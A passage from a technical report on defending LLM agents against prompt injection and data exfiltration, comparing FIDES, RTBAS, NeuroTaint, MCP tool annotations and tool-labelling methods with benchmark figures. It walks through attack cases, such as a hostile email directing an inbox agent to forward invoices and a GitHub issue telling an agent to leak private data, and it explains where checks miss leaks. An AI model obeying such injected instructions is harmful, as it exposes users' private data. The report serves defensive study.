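$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = (\text{trusted}, \_)$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the label of the decision to call the tool, $\ell_1$ to $\ell_n$ are the labels of its arguments, $\sqcup$ takes the stricter of two labels, and the blank means confidentiality doesn't matter. This policy is too strict for the inbox assistant, because the date came from an untrusted message. If the policy requires only the decision and the recipient to be trusted, it allows the call, because the main model never read the message.

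The confidentiality policy allows a call only if $R \subseteq S$, where $R$ is everyone who will receive the data and $S$ is everyone allowed to read it. The reply to the supplier goes out without an approval because the supplier wrote the message and may read what it says. An invoice that only the user and the accounts department may read can't go to a stranger.

In the hostile version, the second model may follow the instruction to forward the invoices, but it has no tool for forwarding them. The worst it can do is return the wrong text, so the supplier might receive a nonsensical reply. Costa and colleagues accept this risk and note that a stricter policy could require the body to be trusted as well.

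This approach doesn't work if the next step depends on what the message says. For example, if the agent should add a meeting to the calendar only when the supplier asks for one, the main model needs some information from the message. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, limiting an attacker's influence to one bit. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the version they tested because most of the test's tasks didn't need it.

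That test, AgentDojo, has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and 36 tasks that an attacker tries to inject. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks against either agent. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded three against FIDES. After inspecting them, Costa and colleagues attributed them to scoring errors, actions that the policy permits, and attacks that only changed some text.

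The checks were expensive in finished work. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | One label for the whole context | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

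The middle column is session taint with richer labels. It halves the number of completed tasks, mostly because the agent reads something untrusted early and then can't act. FIDES recovers some of the loss, except in travel, where the policy lets many tools run in an untrusted context anyway and GPT-4o handled references poorly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's average lead over the single label grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are old, and newer ones may well lose less.

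FIDES does not stop every leak, because it tracks data that the agent copies into a call but not what an observer can infer from the call itself. If the assistant replies to a supplier only when a confidential email says the budget is approved, the supplier can infer the approval from receiving a reply, whatever its content. Preventing such leaks would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action after a private read, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

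*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) handles the spread of labels differently. Before each tool call, a screener picks out the parts of the conversation that the call depends on. RTBAS hides the other parts from the model, combines the labels of what remains, and asks the user only if the combined labels break a policy. The screener is either a language model that judges relevance or a small neural network that uses attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output. If the screener drops something relevant, the agent's answer gets worse, but this shouldn't cause a leak because the model never sees the missing part.

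In the RTBAS paper's AgentDojo test, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated a policy and completed 2% fewer tasks under attack. It still needs the user to confirm some actions. For example, when a shopper asks the agent to look up a cake recipe and buy the special ingredients, what the agent buys has to depend on a stranger's web page, so RTBAS asks the shopper for confirmation.

### After the fact

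For each call to a sink in the log of a finished run, Cai and colleagues' NeuroTaint finds the earlier sources whose content could have reached that call, including through memory. It then tests whether the content did, beginning with cheap tests:

1. When a source returns text, NeuroTaint adds a unique marker to it. If the marker turns up in the sink's arguments, the agent copied the text.
2. It measures how much wording the source and the arguments share.
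3. It compares their meanings, using numerical representations of the two texts.
4. It repeats the comparison with small chunks of the source, in case the relevant passage is one paragraph of a long page.

If all four find nothing, NeuroTaint replaces the source's content with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. A "no" counts as evidence that the source influenced the decision. The answer is a prediction, and its confidence score is the model's own estimate.

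For the harmless message, NeuroTaint should report a flow, because the delivery date travelled from `read_email` to `send_email`. The report would be correct, but nothing would need fixing. In the hostile run, the stranger's address is in both the message and the call, so the text tests may find the flow. If the message had only persuaded the agent to send invoices to someone already in the address book, no text would carry over and NeuroTaint would need the last test. In both cases, the invoices have already been sent by the time NeuroTaint checks.

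Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on their own benchmark, TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, content from a source reaches or influences a sink. In the other half it doesn't, although many of those scenarios still contain both. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES and gave both systems the same source and sink labels, so the test measures how well the systems track data and doesn't evaluate the labelling.

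| | Flows found | Flows missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 13 | 16 | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 108 | 92 | 106 | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |

Precision ($p$) is the share of reported flows that are real, recall ($r$) is the share of real flows that the system reports, and F1 combines them as $2pr/(p+r)$. A system that reported a flow in all 400 scenarios would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. That F1 is higher than FIDES's, which suggests that the benchmark doesn't measure what FIDES is designed to do.

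FIDES is meant to enforce a policy that stops an agent from sending email after reading a stranger's text, whether or not the text had any effect. TaintBench counts this as a false alarm when nothing flowed from source to sink. FIDES also reported nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. All 20 share a set of scenario templates, so the cause may be how Cai and colleagues connected FIDES to those four rather than its method. NeuroTaint and FIDES perform nearly the same on InjecAgent, an older benchmark that counts unsafe actions instead of flows, with F1 scores of 0.994 and 0.993 on the basic version.

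NeuroTaint's errors are concentrated in scenarios where the sink's text is merely on the same topic as the source. It raised a false alarm in all 14 of these scenarios in TaintBench, but in only one of the 140 ordinary scenarios where a source and a sink occur without any flow between them. The emails an inbox assistant writes are usually about the same subject as the messages it has just read, so NeuroTaint's false alarm rate on such an assistant could be well above its benchmark average.

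A second model can sort the harmful flows from the harmless ones. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged, it classed 179 as unsafe, all of them real flows. This removed the 16 false alarms but also let through eight real flows. The reviewer was instructed to treat the benchmark's test markers as sensitive data, which made its task easier than reviewing real email.

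### False alarms, cost and dependence on labels

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, by some of the researchers who built FIDES, has the closest thing to a common measure of false alarms. It counts the approvals an agent needs for the AgentDojo tasks it completes when nobody is attacking, so every approval is a security false alarm. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asks before every consequential call needed 48.2 approvals on average. Using one label for the whole context reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8, with similar completion rates. A developer who put a gate in front of every sink, as IG001 recommends, would get roughly the first figure.

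The number of approvals depends on the model as well as the check. With o4-mini, FIDES needed 36.8 approvals, about twice as many as with o3-mini. The researchers then built an agent called Prudentia, which can consider the labels and policies when it plans, and this cut the number to 19.2. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each call. For an email with ten to-do items, the user then answers one question instead of ten, but one careless answer allows all ten calls.

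| Check | False alarms | Cost | Effect of a missing label |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG001 | Any agent with a source and an ungated sink | No model calls; runs when the code changes | No report for that pair |
| Session taint | Any sink call after the bits are set | Negligible computing, but many blocked tasks | A missed source leaves its bit false; a missed sink is never tested |
| FIDES | Fewer, if the agent can work without reading the data | Extra model calls and some lost tasks | Data carries the wrong label wherever it goes |
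| NeuroTaint | 16 in 200 scenarios without a flow | 0.25 seconds per step on average, after the run | No audit of that source or sink |

Toxic flow analysis belongs with IG001 in this table, except that its data-leak pattern also requires a private source and so reports fewer agents.

A check with more precise tracking still depends just as much on its labels. Costa and colleagues' result of no successful attacks relied on labels that covered every place where an attack could appear, because they marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. A developer labelling a real mailbox or issue tracker doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear. If someone marks `read_email` as trusted by mistake, FIDES will put the stranger's message straight into the main model's context, and its integrity policy will allow the forwarding. The confidentiality policy may still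 stop it if the invoices are labelled correctly.

NeuroTaint has an advantage here because it keeps a log of each run. If a developer discovers months later that a tool called `process()` sends email, they can add it to the list of sinks and audit the old runs again. This works less well for a missing source, because NeuroTaint would not have added a marker to that tool's output during the original run and would have to rely on the other tests.

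## Can one classification work across frameworks and tool servers?

The four roles and the rules built on them can work across frameworks and tool servers, because every framework gives an agent much the same parts: tools, instructions and sometimes approval gates. Labels for individual tools are harder to reuse. Two tools called `read_email` may share only a name, and MCP's vocabulary for describing tools can't express all four roles.

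### One record for several frameworks

Here is the code that creates the inbox assistant in two frameworks, simplified and without the tools themselves:

```
# OpenAI Agents SDK
agent = Agent(
    name="inbox-assistant",
    instructions="Manage the user's inbox.",
    tools=[read_email, format_date, send_email])

# LangGraph
agent = create_react_agent(
    model,
    name="inbox-assistant",
    prompt="Manage the user's inbox.",
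    tools=[read_email, format_date, send_email])
```

A rule that looks for `Agent(...)` would miss the second version. Krishnegowda's agentic-guard therefore has one parser per framework, which translates the code into common records for agents and tools. Both versions become roughly this:

```
Agent: inbox-assistant
    instructions:    fixed text
    approval gates:  none
    tools:
        read_email    source    privilege 1, untrusted output
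        format_date   neutral
        send_email    sink      privilege 2, irreversible
```

Rule IG001 reads only this record, so it reports the same problem in both versions. Krishnegowda compares the design to LLVM, a compiler toolkit that translates many programming languages into one intermediate form, and that form into instructions for many processors. Ten rules for five frameworks would take 50 implementations without the shared record, but only five parsers and ten rules with it, and the difference grows with the number of frameworks. All the parsers take their labels from one file, so an entry for `send_email` applies to every framework.

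The translation can go wrong where frameworks differ in behaviour as well as in naming. Agentic-guard accepts `interrupt_before` in LangGraph and `StopAtTools` in the OpenAI Agents SDK as approval gates, and records a gate on `send_email` in either case. But a setting that stopped the run just after `send_email` had executed would not be a gate, since the email would already have gone. The name `StopAtTools` doesn't make clear whether the agent stops before or after the call. Whoever writes a parser has to test what such a setting does, or the rule will pass agents that nobody supervises.

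According to the project page for *agentic-guard*, the analyser supports LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, in Python files and notebooks. Parsers for Microsoft's Agent Framework and MCP servers are planned. It does not support the AutoGen, CrewAI and Swarm frameworks, or any TypeScript code. Another scanner, agent-shield, also uses a separate adapter for each framework, and already covers LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and MCP servers.

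The missing MCP parser is a bigger gap than the missing frameworks. When an agent gets its tools over MCP, its own code may contain only a server's address. The host gets the list of tools by sending the server a `tools/list` request, so a parser that reads only the agent's code won't find a tool such as `read_email` to label. A check has to request the list from the running server, or read the server's source code if available.

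### Which tool a label belongs to

A server can list its tools by name, but different servers use the same names. For Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, researchers launched and inspected 1,470 servers from two public registries. They found 775 name collisions, according to a summary in tianpan.co's *MCP Server Sprawl* (2026). The name `search` appeared on 32 servers, and `get_user` and `execute_query` on 11 each.

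The forum post *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures* describes one of these collisions in the code editor Cursor. The user who wrote it had connected one server for GitHub and one for Obsidian, a note-taking program, and both offered `get_file_contents`. Cursor sent a call meant for Obsidian to GitHub's tool, which returned an error because the repository's owner was missing. A check that looks up labels by name alone can confuse the two tools without raising an error, even though GitHub's may return text that strangers wrote in a public repository and Obsidian's returns the user's private notes.

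Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) suggests that a host put a server identifier in front of each tool's name. It warns against using a server's self-reported name, which may not be unique. The warning matters even more for classification, because an attacker could name a server "github" and inherit the real one's labels. The host should base the identifier on something it can determine without relying on the server's report, such as the address it connects to or the installed package.

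A label also needs to record which version of the tool it describes. Suppose the maintainers of `format_date` add a feature that looks up public holidays through a web service. The tool now sends its input to an outside company, so it may be an external sink, even if the old label was correct for the old version. The Model Context Protocol's definition of a tool has no version field. For a server that runs from an installed package, a labeller can record the package's version number. For a remote server, the labeller can store a fingerprint of the tool's definition, a short code computed from its text that changes when the text does. The fingerprint is less reliable than a version number because the operator can change the code behind a tool without changing its definition.

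The label then belongs to a combination of three things:

$$(\text{server},\ \text{tool},\ \text{version}) \mapsto \text{set of roles}$$

Organisations can share entries like these, but only as a starting point, because a tool's roles also depend on how it is deployed. If a developer restricts who `send_email` can send to, and so removes its external-sink role, that change shouldn't go back into the shared list.

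Even the list of tools on one server can differ between users, because the specification allows it to depend on the caller's credentials. An administrator's agent might have a `delete_repository` tool that an ordinary user's agent doesn't, so someone who labels the server from an ordinary account may miss some of its most dangerous tools. Under the July 2026 version, though, the list must not depend on the connection, so two agents with the same permissions can use the same labels.

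Each tool needs its own label, even though labelling whole servers would be easier, because a server's general purpose is a poor guide to the roles of its tools. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, sorted the tools of 100 popular server projects by what they do and found tools for web access, file access and running commands across very different kinds of servers.

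### MCP's four annotations

The obvious people to label a server's tools are the people who wrote them. Since March 2025, MCP has let them publish annotations with each tool. Apart from a display title, there are four, and each is true or false:

| Annotation | Default | Meaning if true | Bearing on the four roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | False | The tool doesn't modify its environment | Not an effect sink; may be anything else |
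| `destructiveHint` | True | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not only add them | Grades an effect sink; has no meaning for a read-only tool |
| `idempotentHint` | False | Repeating the same call has no further effect | None; it helps a host decide whether to retry |
| `openWorldHint` | True | The tool may interact with an open-ended set of outside entities | Untrusted source, external sink, or both |

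None of them marks a private source, though several open proposals would add something of the kind. `openWorldHint` also doesn't distinguish reading from sending. Combining it with `readOnlyHint` helps less than one might expect, as these tools show when their authors annotate them honestly:

| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `openWorldHint` | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_email` | True | True | Untrusted source, private source |
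| `web_search` | True | True | Untrusted source, usually external sink |
| `format_date` | True | False | Neutral |
| Payroll lookup | True | False | Private source |
| Memory, reading | True | False | Private source, and untrusted if notes can contain outside text |

The payroll lookup has the same annotations as the neutral tool `format_date`, although it returns everybody's salary. The memory tool is the specification's example of a closed world. That label reasonably describes what the tool contacts, but it leaves out where the stored notes came from.

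Sending an email only adds a message, so an honest tool author could well set `destructiveHint` to false for `send_email`. A host that asked for confirmation only before destructive calls would then let the inbox assistant forward the invoices without confirmation.

If a server publishes no annotations for a tool, the cautious default is for the host to treat the tool as potentially destructive and open-world. There is no such default for private data, because no annotation covers it. The defaults also hide whether anyone has looked at the tool. Once a program has filled in `openWorldHint: true`, there is no way to tell whether the author chose that value or left it unset. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for the C# library, avoids this by giving each annotation a third value, null, for "unspecified", and stating separately what a client should assume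 in that case. A classification should store the null, since it is the only sign that the tool is still unknown.

### Should a host believe them?

An attacker who runs a tool server also writes its annotations, and can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes the user's files. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, this worried the designers from the start. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought annotations would be very useful if clients could trust them, but asked what clients could do with them otherwise. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title.

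As a compromise, the specification defines all the annotations as hints, untrusted by default, and lets each client decide which servers to trust. According to the blog, most clients trust a server once it has been installed. These clients therefore trust a package someone found last week as much as the company's own payroll server.

Hosmer's rule is safe, but a little stricter than it needs to be. A host risks little by believing an untrusted server that marks a tool as destructive, because the only result is an extra confirmation. It can't accept reassuring values such as `readOnlyHint: true`, because these remove a confirmation. Accepting alarming values still carries some risk, since a malicious server could publish them for harmless tools until the user got used to clicking "approve".

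If a company trusts a server, for example because it runs the server itself, it can use the hints to let agents call read-only tools without asking and to require approval for destructive ones. It can also write policies that combine the hints with other information. The blog's example is a rule that blocks open-world tools in any session that has accessed private data. The hints identify the open-world tools, but the company has to keep its own list of which tools return private data.

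Even honest server authors can set `openWorldHint` wrongly, because the right value depends on what counts as "external". That may mean outside the company's network or outside the user's computer, and only the organisation that deploys the agent can decide which. Vetting the server's authors therefore won't prevent these errors.

The hints also have no effect unless a host acts on them, and *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) found that 32 of 41 open-source hosts have no approval step in their default setup.

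### What servers actually declare

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) counted the annotations in MCP's official registry, a public directory of servers. They mainly wanted to know whether an agent can recover from half-finished work, such as a trip with a flight booked and no hotel, but the count is just as useful for security labels.

Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the registry on 27 July 2026, when it had 18,688 distinct servers. They left out the 9,454 with no remote address, about half, because examining them would have meant running their code. They sent a `tools/list` request to each of the other 9,234 and called no tools. Only 4,838 returned at least one tool, and nearly all the rest failed to connect. Those 4,838 servers listed 98,291 tools, with a median of 11 per server. This is by far the largest count available, but it covers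 only about a quarter of the servers in the registry.

One publisher, pipeworx-io, raised the overall annotation rates. It accounted for 1,274 of the servers and 45.0% of the tools, and every one of its tools had all four annotations. Across all publishers, 74.0% of tools had at least one of the four annotations and 61.7% had all four. Without pipeworx-io, the figures were 52.8% and 30.3%.

The same publisher, pipeworx-io, also dominates the annotation values. Each of the four annotations can be true, false or absent, so there are $3^4 = 81$ possible patterns. One pattern (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) covered 39.9% of all tools. Without pipeworx-io, it covered 7.3%, and the most common pattern was no annotations at all, at 47.2%. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the presence of an annotation is little evidence that anybody chose it. The pattern may still be accurate,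 since a publisher with thousands of simple lookup tools could correctly give them all the same values. Counting declarations can't show whether the values are accurate, and nobody has checked.

Other publishers do make some distinctions between tools, but mostly coarse ones. Among servers with several tools and at least one annotation, 76.7% used more than one pattern, but on the median server that published annotations, one pattern covered 79.4% of the tools.

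`destructiveHint` is the annotation most directly about harm, but it is rarely informative. About 658 of every 1,000 tools had it, but some 528 of those were also marked read-only, which makes the value meaningless. That leaves 129 tools where it gave the host any information, and it was true for 31 of them. Leaving out pipeworx-io hardly changes the last two figures, which become 117 and 32.

A host that followed the defaults would therefore treat the 26.0% of tools with no annotations as potentially destructive, along with the 3.1% that their authors marked that way. Counted by tool, about nine in ten of its warnings would be due to missing annotations. Users who learned to dismiss those warnings would probably also dismiss the ones about tools marked as destructive.

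Smaller samples have found fewer annotations:

| Sample | Tools | Tools with any annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov, all reachable remote servers | 98,291 | 74.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 52.8% |
| Random draw from the registry | 2,766 | 41.2% |
| Shi and colleagues, 100 popular GitHub projects | 1,856 | 17.5% |

The third row comes from *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), which found that 72 servers annotated every tool, 122 annotated none, and no server annotated only some. If that holds generally, the way to get more annotations is to persuade more maintainers to start, because those who start tend to annotate all their tools.

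The last row is 325 tools out of 1,856. Shi and colleagues ranked GitHub projects by stars, so their sample contains the servers developers have noticed most, and they probably collected the data some months before the other two studies. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* warns that hand-picked samples exaggerate how common annotations are, by 17.3 percentage points in its own comparison. Shi and colleagues' sample is also hand-picked but has the lowest share of annotated tools, so the bias evidently doesn't always run in that direction. None of the samples weights tools by how often agents use them, though a developer deciding whether to rely on annotations would most like to know the share weighted that way.

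### Requiring labels at the boundary

If optional hints are sparse and can't express the roles, MCP could require better ones. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose that every server supply at least three tags:

- capabilities, such as read-only, read-write or execute
- confidentiality, meaning whether the information is sensitive
- trust level, meaning whether the output is verified or untrusted

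Together, these cover all four roles. Untrusted sources and private sources each have their own tag, and a capability such as `external_write` marks an external sink. A tag can also have the value "unsure", which distinguishes an unknown tool or piece of data from a harmless one.

Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes, with tools to list events, update an event and send email. A user's appointment at a clinic for a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and gives the reason in an email to a colleague. There is no attacker, so a check that looked only for untrusted sources would miss this disclosure. The tags mark the appointment's title as private and `send_email` as able to write externally, so a program outside the model can block the flow.

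Doshi and colleagues sort flows into four tiers. The blocklist contains flows that the program always stops, such as private data going into an email. The allowlist contains flows that need no confirmation. A third tier contains doubtful cases, which the program asks the user about. The fourth, the "mustlist", contains calls that the agent is required to make, which is less common in a security check. For example, after the agent updates an event, it must email every attendee. A check with only source and sink labels can't detect that a required email is missing, though it can block one that contains private data.

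Doshi and colleagues tested the idea by modelling the calendar agent in Alloy, a language for formal models. Alloy's analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the policies were absent, but found none when they were applied. Harmless sequences, such as rescheduling an event and notifying the participants, were still possible under the policies. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and leave the agent able to do its job. But the test assumes that the tags are right, and there was no working system to test with real tools.

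Making the tags mandatory would get every field filled in, but tool authors might not choose the values carefully. Pipeworx-io's 44,227 fully annotated tools show how easily a publisher can fill in every field, and an author on a deadline may well copy the values from the previous tool. Doshi and colleagues accept that required tags from strangers still need some basis for trust. They suggest that companies use only approved vendors or have someone certify the labels, and they hope that software will eventually check some tags against a tool's code.

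*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a gateway between the host and its tool servers that lets the organisation deploying the agent supply or correct the tools' labels. Each tool has two required labels, which rate the confidentiality of what it reads and of where it writes as high or low. Optional labels list what the tool needs to work, such as particular network addresses, folders or programs. The gateway tracks the confidentiality of the session and blocks calls that break its policy.

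Ntousakis works through an attack on GitHub's MCP server much like the one in Microsoft's example, in which an issue in a public repository contains instructions for the agent to publish private data. In SAMOS, reading the public issues makes the session low-confidentiality, so the gateway blocks the agent when it then tries to read a private repository. Microsoft's check allows the private read and blocks the public comment. SAMOS stops the attack a step sooner, but it would also stop a developer's agent from consulting a private design document about a publicly reported bug, even if the agent published nothing. Ntousakis covers only this case and gives no count of false alarms.

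The labels also have to depend on the data a tool returns, because a tool like GitHub's `get_file_contents` reads both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests either having the tool return a label with each result or splitting it into `get_public_file` and `get_private_file`. Splitting gives each tool a fixed label that a check can read in advance, but the model then has to choose the right tool.

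In terms of the four roles, SAMOS has labels for private sources (high reads) and, roughly, external sinks (low writes), but none for untrusted sources. In the GitHub attack, "public" serves as a proxy for "untrusted". That doesn't work for `read_email`, whose output is confidential but may contain a stranger's instructions. If an email told the agent to delete the user's files, no private data would move anywhere less confidential, so the two required labels would not cause the gateway to block the deletion.

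SAMOS also treats each new connection from a client as a new session. Since MCP no longer has sessions, a gateway needs the host to identify which requests belong to the same conversation. The gateway can't track tools that bypass it, such as a shell built into the host.

The optional labels may be the most useful part of the design, because a deployer can enforce some of them. If the label for `format_date` lists no network access, the deployer can run the server in a container (an isolated environment with its own permissions) that has none. If the label is false, the tool still can't send data over the network. This works only for servers that the organisation runs itself. With a remote server, the host has to trust the operator to handle the data as the label says.

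## How are tools labelled, and how accurate is each method?

Security researchers label tools in four main ways. They match a tool's name against a list, have a language model read its description, run the tool and watch what happens, or analyse its source code. The methods that examine more of the tool tend to find roles that simpler methods miss, but no single method can establish that a tool is neutral.

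Published accuracy figures are often above 90%, but many measure only how well a model's labels agree with those of people who read the same descriptions. That agreement doesn't show that the descriptions are complete. The annotations that server authors publish can't replace this labelling because, as Doshi and colleagues point out, clients can't rely on server authors to provide labels.

### Matching names

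Krishnegowda's agentic-guard keeps its labels in a text file, `taxonomy.yaml`, with one list of sources and one of sinks. Each entry has a pattern, such as `read_email`, and the grades that go with it. The analyser looks for each pattern in the tool's name and in its docstring, the description that a programmer writes inside a Python function. It ignores capital letters:

```
for each entry in the taxonomy:
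    if the entry's pattern occurs anywhere in the tool's name or docstring:
        give the tool the entry's label
```

"Anywhere" includes the middle of a word. The table applies this rule to five hypothetical tools, using only the patterns `read_email` and `send_email`. Other entries in the file might match some of the tools that these two miss.

| Tool | Docstring | Label from the rule | Correct label |
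|---|---|---|---|
| `read_email` | Fetches one email | Source | Source |
| `mark_unread_email` | Marks a message as unread | Source | Effect sink |
| `readEmail` | Fetches one email | None | Source |
| `format_date` | Formats a date for `send_email` | Sink | Neutral |
| `process` | Processes an order (and emails a copy) | None, if the docstring omits the email | Sink |

`mark_unread_email` matches because its name ends in "read_email". It changes the mailbox but returns no text from the email, so it isn't a source. Agentic-guard would report an agent that had only this tool and `send_email`, although the agent couldn't read mail. Splitting names into whole words at underscores and capital letters would fix this false match and the miss on `readEmail`. It wouldn't help with `process`, because neither the name nor the docstring mentions sending.

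Krishnegowda defends relying on names by pointing out that the model also chooses tools by name and docstring, so developers have to make these descriptive. The argument is good for a tool's main purpose but weaker for its side effects. A tool called `process_order` can be well named and still email a copy of the order to someone, because the agent doesn't need to know about the copy to use the tool correctly.

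According to the project page for *agentic-guard*, a planned rule, IG003, will search each function's code for calls to libraries that send mail, run commands or make web requests. Krishnegowda expects the rule to close most of the gap. It will need that code, so it won't help with a remote tool server that publishes only descriptions.

Nobody has published the precision or recall of agentic-guard's tool labels, and Krishnegowda's scan of nine codebases mostly found problems that don't depend on those labels. The nearest evidence is in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which tested a different keyword matcher on 100 MCP tools. A language model agreed with human labels more often than the keyword matcher and two other simple methods did. One of those methods grouped tools into broad permission levels, and the other copied the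 label of the tool with the most similar text.

Name matching costs nothing to run, sends no data anywhere, and gives the same answer every time. When a label is wrong, a developer can find the responsible line in the file and change it. Anyone can contribute an entry without writing code, although contributors haven't had long to do so. PyPI's *recent updates for agentic-guard* (2026) dates version 0.1.0 to 3 May 2026.

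### Reading descriptions

Zhao and colleagues built a system called MCP-SEC to label 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers. It connects to each server, requests the tool list, and stores every tool's name, description and input schema. It then shows a language model all of one server's tools together, so the model can interpret a vague name such as `search` in context. For each tool, the model writes a short summary, explains its reasoning, and assigns any of three capabilities that apply:

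- **External ingestion** means fetching text from outside sources that an attacker might control.
- **Privacy access** means reading sensitive local files or user data.
- **Network access** means sending or publishing arbitrary text to someone outside.

These correspond closely to the untrusted source, the private source and the external sink. MCP-SEC has no equivalent of the effect sink, so a tool that only deletes files would get no label. Zhao and colleagues mention file writing and command execution as future work.

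Three reviewers then checked the model's labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. Measured against the reviewers' final labels, the model did well:

| Capability | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| External ingestion | 86.5% | 99.2% |
| Privacy access | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Network access | 81.1% | 99.6% |
| Overall | 85.5% | 98.0% |

At these overall rates, the model would find 980 of every 1,000 capabilities that the tools have, and add about 166 that they don't. Erring toward extra labels is sensible, since a reviewer can delete a wrong label more easily than notice a missing one.

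The recall is probably too high, however, because the reviewers checked the model's answers instead of labelling the tools themselves. They saw the model's summary, reasoning and answer, with the original description for reference, and marked the answer as correct or incorrect. The work took 71 hours, an average of 21 seconds per tool. A simple tool such as `read_file` took about 10 seconds, and a complicated one took 50 to 60. Someone who reads a plausible explanation for 10 seconds may not look for a capability that the explanation leaves out, and a capability that both the model and the reviewers overlook doesn't lower the measured recall.

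The reviewers also disagreed with one another to some extent. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.72. Kappa corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For example, if two reviewers each labelled 10% of tools as sinks, choosing them at random, they would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of tools. A kappa of 0.72 would then correspond to observed agreement of about 95%. That is respectable, but two careful reviewers reading the same descriptions would still disagree on about one tool in twenty.

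Yan's study avoids the problem of reviewers seeing the model's answers. Three people independently labelled 120 tools, using only each tool's name, description and input schema. Their labels recorded what the tool does (such as reading, deleting or sending), what sensitive data it handles, and whether it affects anything beyond the user's own environment. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test it:

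| What the model had to match | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|
| The exact set of actions | 69.0% |
| The main action | 90.0% |
| The sensitivity of the data | 77.8% |
| Effects beyond the user's environment | 86.9% |

For about a fifth of the tools, the model got the main action right but missed or added another. Missing one action would be dangerous with a tool that both reads a file and uploads it. Yan deliberately chose many ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the model would probably do better on an ordinary collection. The study also has no label for text that an attacker may have written, so it can't show how well a model recognises untrusted sources.

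In Yan's test, the model agreed with people less often about data sensitivity than about a tool's main action or outside effects, and privacy access had the lowest recall in Zhao and colleagues' test. A plausible reason is that a description can show that a tool reads a folder, but whether the folder is confidential depends on the company that connected it.

A model can match people much more closely when the tool descriptions are better. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), OpenAI's o1 and human annotators independently labelled 80 tools from the InjecAgent benchmark on five security attributes, with an overall kappa of 0.95. In one disagreement, people rated a tool that opens web pages as moderately sensitive because it could help with phishing, while the model rated it as low. Both the model and the annotators had a specification of each tool's output,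 which is what a labeller needs to recognise a source. The MCP tools in Zhao and colleagues' collection typically came with only a name, a description and an input schema.

The best evidence on untrusted sources comes from *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), whose system has the confusingly similar name MCPSEC. Using only a tool's description, the system prompts a model to consider the different ways a programmer could have implemented the tool, and whether outside text would reach the agent in any of them. For comparison, human evaluators examined the tools themselves, so their judgements did not depend on the same descriptions.

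Evaluators confirmed that 95 of 177 tools on 20 widely used servers were vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. MCPSEC had flagged 94 of the 95, while a simpler agent that repeatedly revised its own answers found 81. The analysis cost an average of $1.65 per server. MCPSEC is designed to keep any plausible flow of outside text, even if the tool's description doesn't establish it, so its high recall comes with some false alarms. It also relies on the descriptions being truthful. Recall could be lower on less popular servers, which may have worse descriptions.

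An outside labeller can sometimes get only a tool's description. Zhang and colleagues counted 18,770 active servers in the official MCP registry, and 3,007 of them (16.0%) had a remote address but no published package or link to source code.

### Running the tool

Zhao and colleagues then tested the 5,666 tools that still looked risky after the first stage. For each suspected capability, they wrote a request that named the tool to use. A program entered these requests in the code editor Cursor by controlling the mouse and keyboard. Where possible, they planted something recognisable: a known text for the tool to fetch, a fake secret for it to read, or a marker for it to send. A model then read the chat log and judged whether the tool had shown the capability, and three people checked that judgement.

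The tests confirmed at least one capability in 1,062 tools, or 18.7% of the candidates:

| Confirmed capabilities | Tools |
|---|---|
| External ingestion only | 472 |
| Privacy access only | 391 |
| Network access only | 180 |
| External ingestion and privacy access | 9 |
| Privacy access and network access | 4 |
| External ingestion and network access | 4 |
| All three | 2 |

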